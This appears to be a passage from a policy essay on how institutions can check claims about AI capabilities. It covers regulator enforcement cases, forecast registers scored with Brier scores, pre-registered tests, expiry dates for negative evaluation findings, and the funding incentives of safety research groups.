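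Penalties are often small even when the losses are large. The FTC accused another company, Air AI, of taking millions of dollars from small businesses by misleading them about how much they would earn. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but that the operators could not pay it and would hand over $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total. A promoter who expects to spend the money before a case ends has little to fear from such a judgment. The FTC protects business customers as well as consumers, as DLA Piper (2026) notes in discussing the FTC's case against the marketing company CMG.

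The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similarly protects investors. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its system for taking drive-through restaurant orders removed the need for human order-takers. In fact, people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

Both agencies can challenge specific claims that a product works reliably or in ordinary conditions. They can do much less about a promise to transform the legal profession, which courts tend to treat as sales talk. American securities law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts come with suitable warnings. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by making its claims vaguer or presenting them as forecasts, which also makes them less useful to everyone else.

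Enforcement has narrowed too. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach", in which the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do but has cut back on cases about the capabilities themselves. In December 2025, for example, it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Nobody polices most claims that understate what AI can do. A consultant who used a study of a three-year-old model to persuade a hospital that AI can't read scans would not face FTC action.

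### Procedures an institution could adopt

An institution can do some of this checking itself. The easiest way to start is to add the speaker's exact words and the kind of claim to its record of claims, probabilities and checking dates, and to record dismissals in the same way. If a claim names no task or date, the institution marks it as impossible to score. After a year, it can see which companies and critics make the most claims like this.

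The usual way to score such a register is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The regulator who gave twenty claims a 25% chance each saw twelve come true. Each true claim adds 0.75² = 0.5625 and each false one adds 0.25² = 0.0625, so the average is about 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 the regulator would have scored by answering 50% every time.

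There is evidence that a government office can keep score of its forecasts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them accurate but too cautious, since events that the analysts called likely happened more often than the stated probabilities implied. An office that finds such a bias can correct for it. The study did not test whether keeping score improved later forecasts, and intelligence analysts may face easier questions than someone judging AI.

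The case for fixing the questions before seeing the results is stronger. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government before and after 2000, when researchers began to register in advance which outcome they would measure. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things changed over those years, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But researchers can more easily report a benefit if they choose the outcome after seeing the data, and a company can do the same if it has twenty benchmarks to choose from. CAISI applied the same principle as registration when it decided to fix its tests beforehand.

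Fixed questions can miss an ability that nobody expected, and they can become too easy for newer models, as AISI's hacking tasks did. An evaluator can use a fixed set of questions to judge claims and also explore freely, as long as the report separates the two sets of results.

Phased drug trials show that tying actions to test results in advance can also work well. The evidence from AI is thinner, because companies mostly set their own conditions and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. A public body can bind itself more firmly, but it has to choose the trigger carefully. Suppose the city that feared an attack on its water supply had decided to install manual controls once a model completed Cooling Tower. It would have waited after the April test and started work after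 the May test. If the work takes a year, starting in May is too late, and the city should have chosen an easier task as its trigger and asked for regular retests.

Paying a critic on each side is still mostly a proposal. Before an expensive decision, an institution would pay one person to argue that the system can do less than its promoters say and another to argue that it can do more than its detractors say, with the same pay for both whatever it decides. The institution should hire critics who believe what they argue, because in experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people told to play devil's advocate provoked less original thinking than people who really disagreed. It should not expect the critics to agree at the end. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median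 estimate moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The discussions were more useful for finding nearer events that would change people's minds, and the institution can add those to the register as questions.

Nobody seems to have tested expiry dates on negative findings, but AISI's experience is a good argument for them. An evaluator who reports that a model can't do something could use the rate of progress to set a date after which nobody should rely on the finding. If models can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, a finding that they fail at four-hour tasks will be out of date once that length doubles twice. That would take about nine months at AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, or 16 months at its earlier estimate of eight. A cautious evaluator might allow six months, or less if a new version comes out first, since a newer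 version overturned the Cooling Tower result after only about a month. An expired finding leaves open whether AI can do the task, so it isn't evidence that AI can.

The same habit would have helped after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, which readers kept citing without asking what had changed. It takes little effort, because the evaluator only has to write a date. A retest takes more, and an institution that can't run one should say that its information is out of date rather than quietly renew the old verdict.

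### The incentives of safety research groups

Safety research groups often check other people's claims, but they also have interests. A group that raises money by warning about dangerous AI gains from a frightening result. A group that relies on an AI company for money or early access to models may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company. The specialists who told Galanos that they exaggerated were seeking ordinary research funds, and good intentions are unlikely to protect safety researchers from the same temptation.

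In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, whose capability index many safety researchers use. After the announcement, Epoch AI disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from speaking earlier and that it should have negotiated harder. It later tested the o3 that OpenAI released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, though OpenAI's figure had come from a different version with more computing power.

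A safety group can avoid the worst of this by publishing who pays for its work and on what terms, and by refusing contracts that let a company delay or block its results. It should give tests that found little danger as much prominence as tests that found a lot, and report how many attempts and prompts it took to produce an alarming example, as it would ask a company to do. It should also record its own warnings in a register, with probabilities and dates, including those that do not come true. Before running a test, it can write down which result would make it less worried, because if no result would, the test is not measuring anything the group is unsure about.

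Most of these proposals would reduce a group's publicity. Funders can make that easier to accept by committing money for several years, so that a group's next grant doesn't depend on whether its last study had frightening results.
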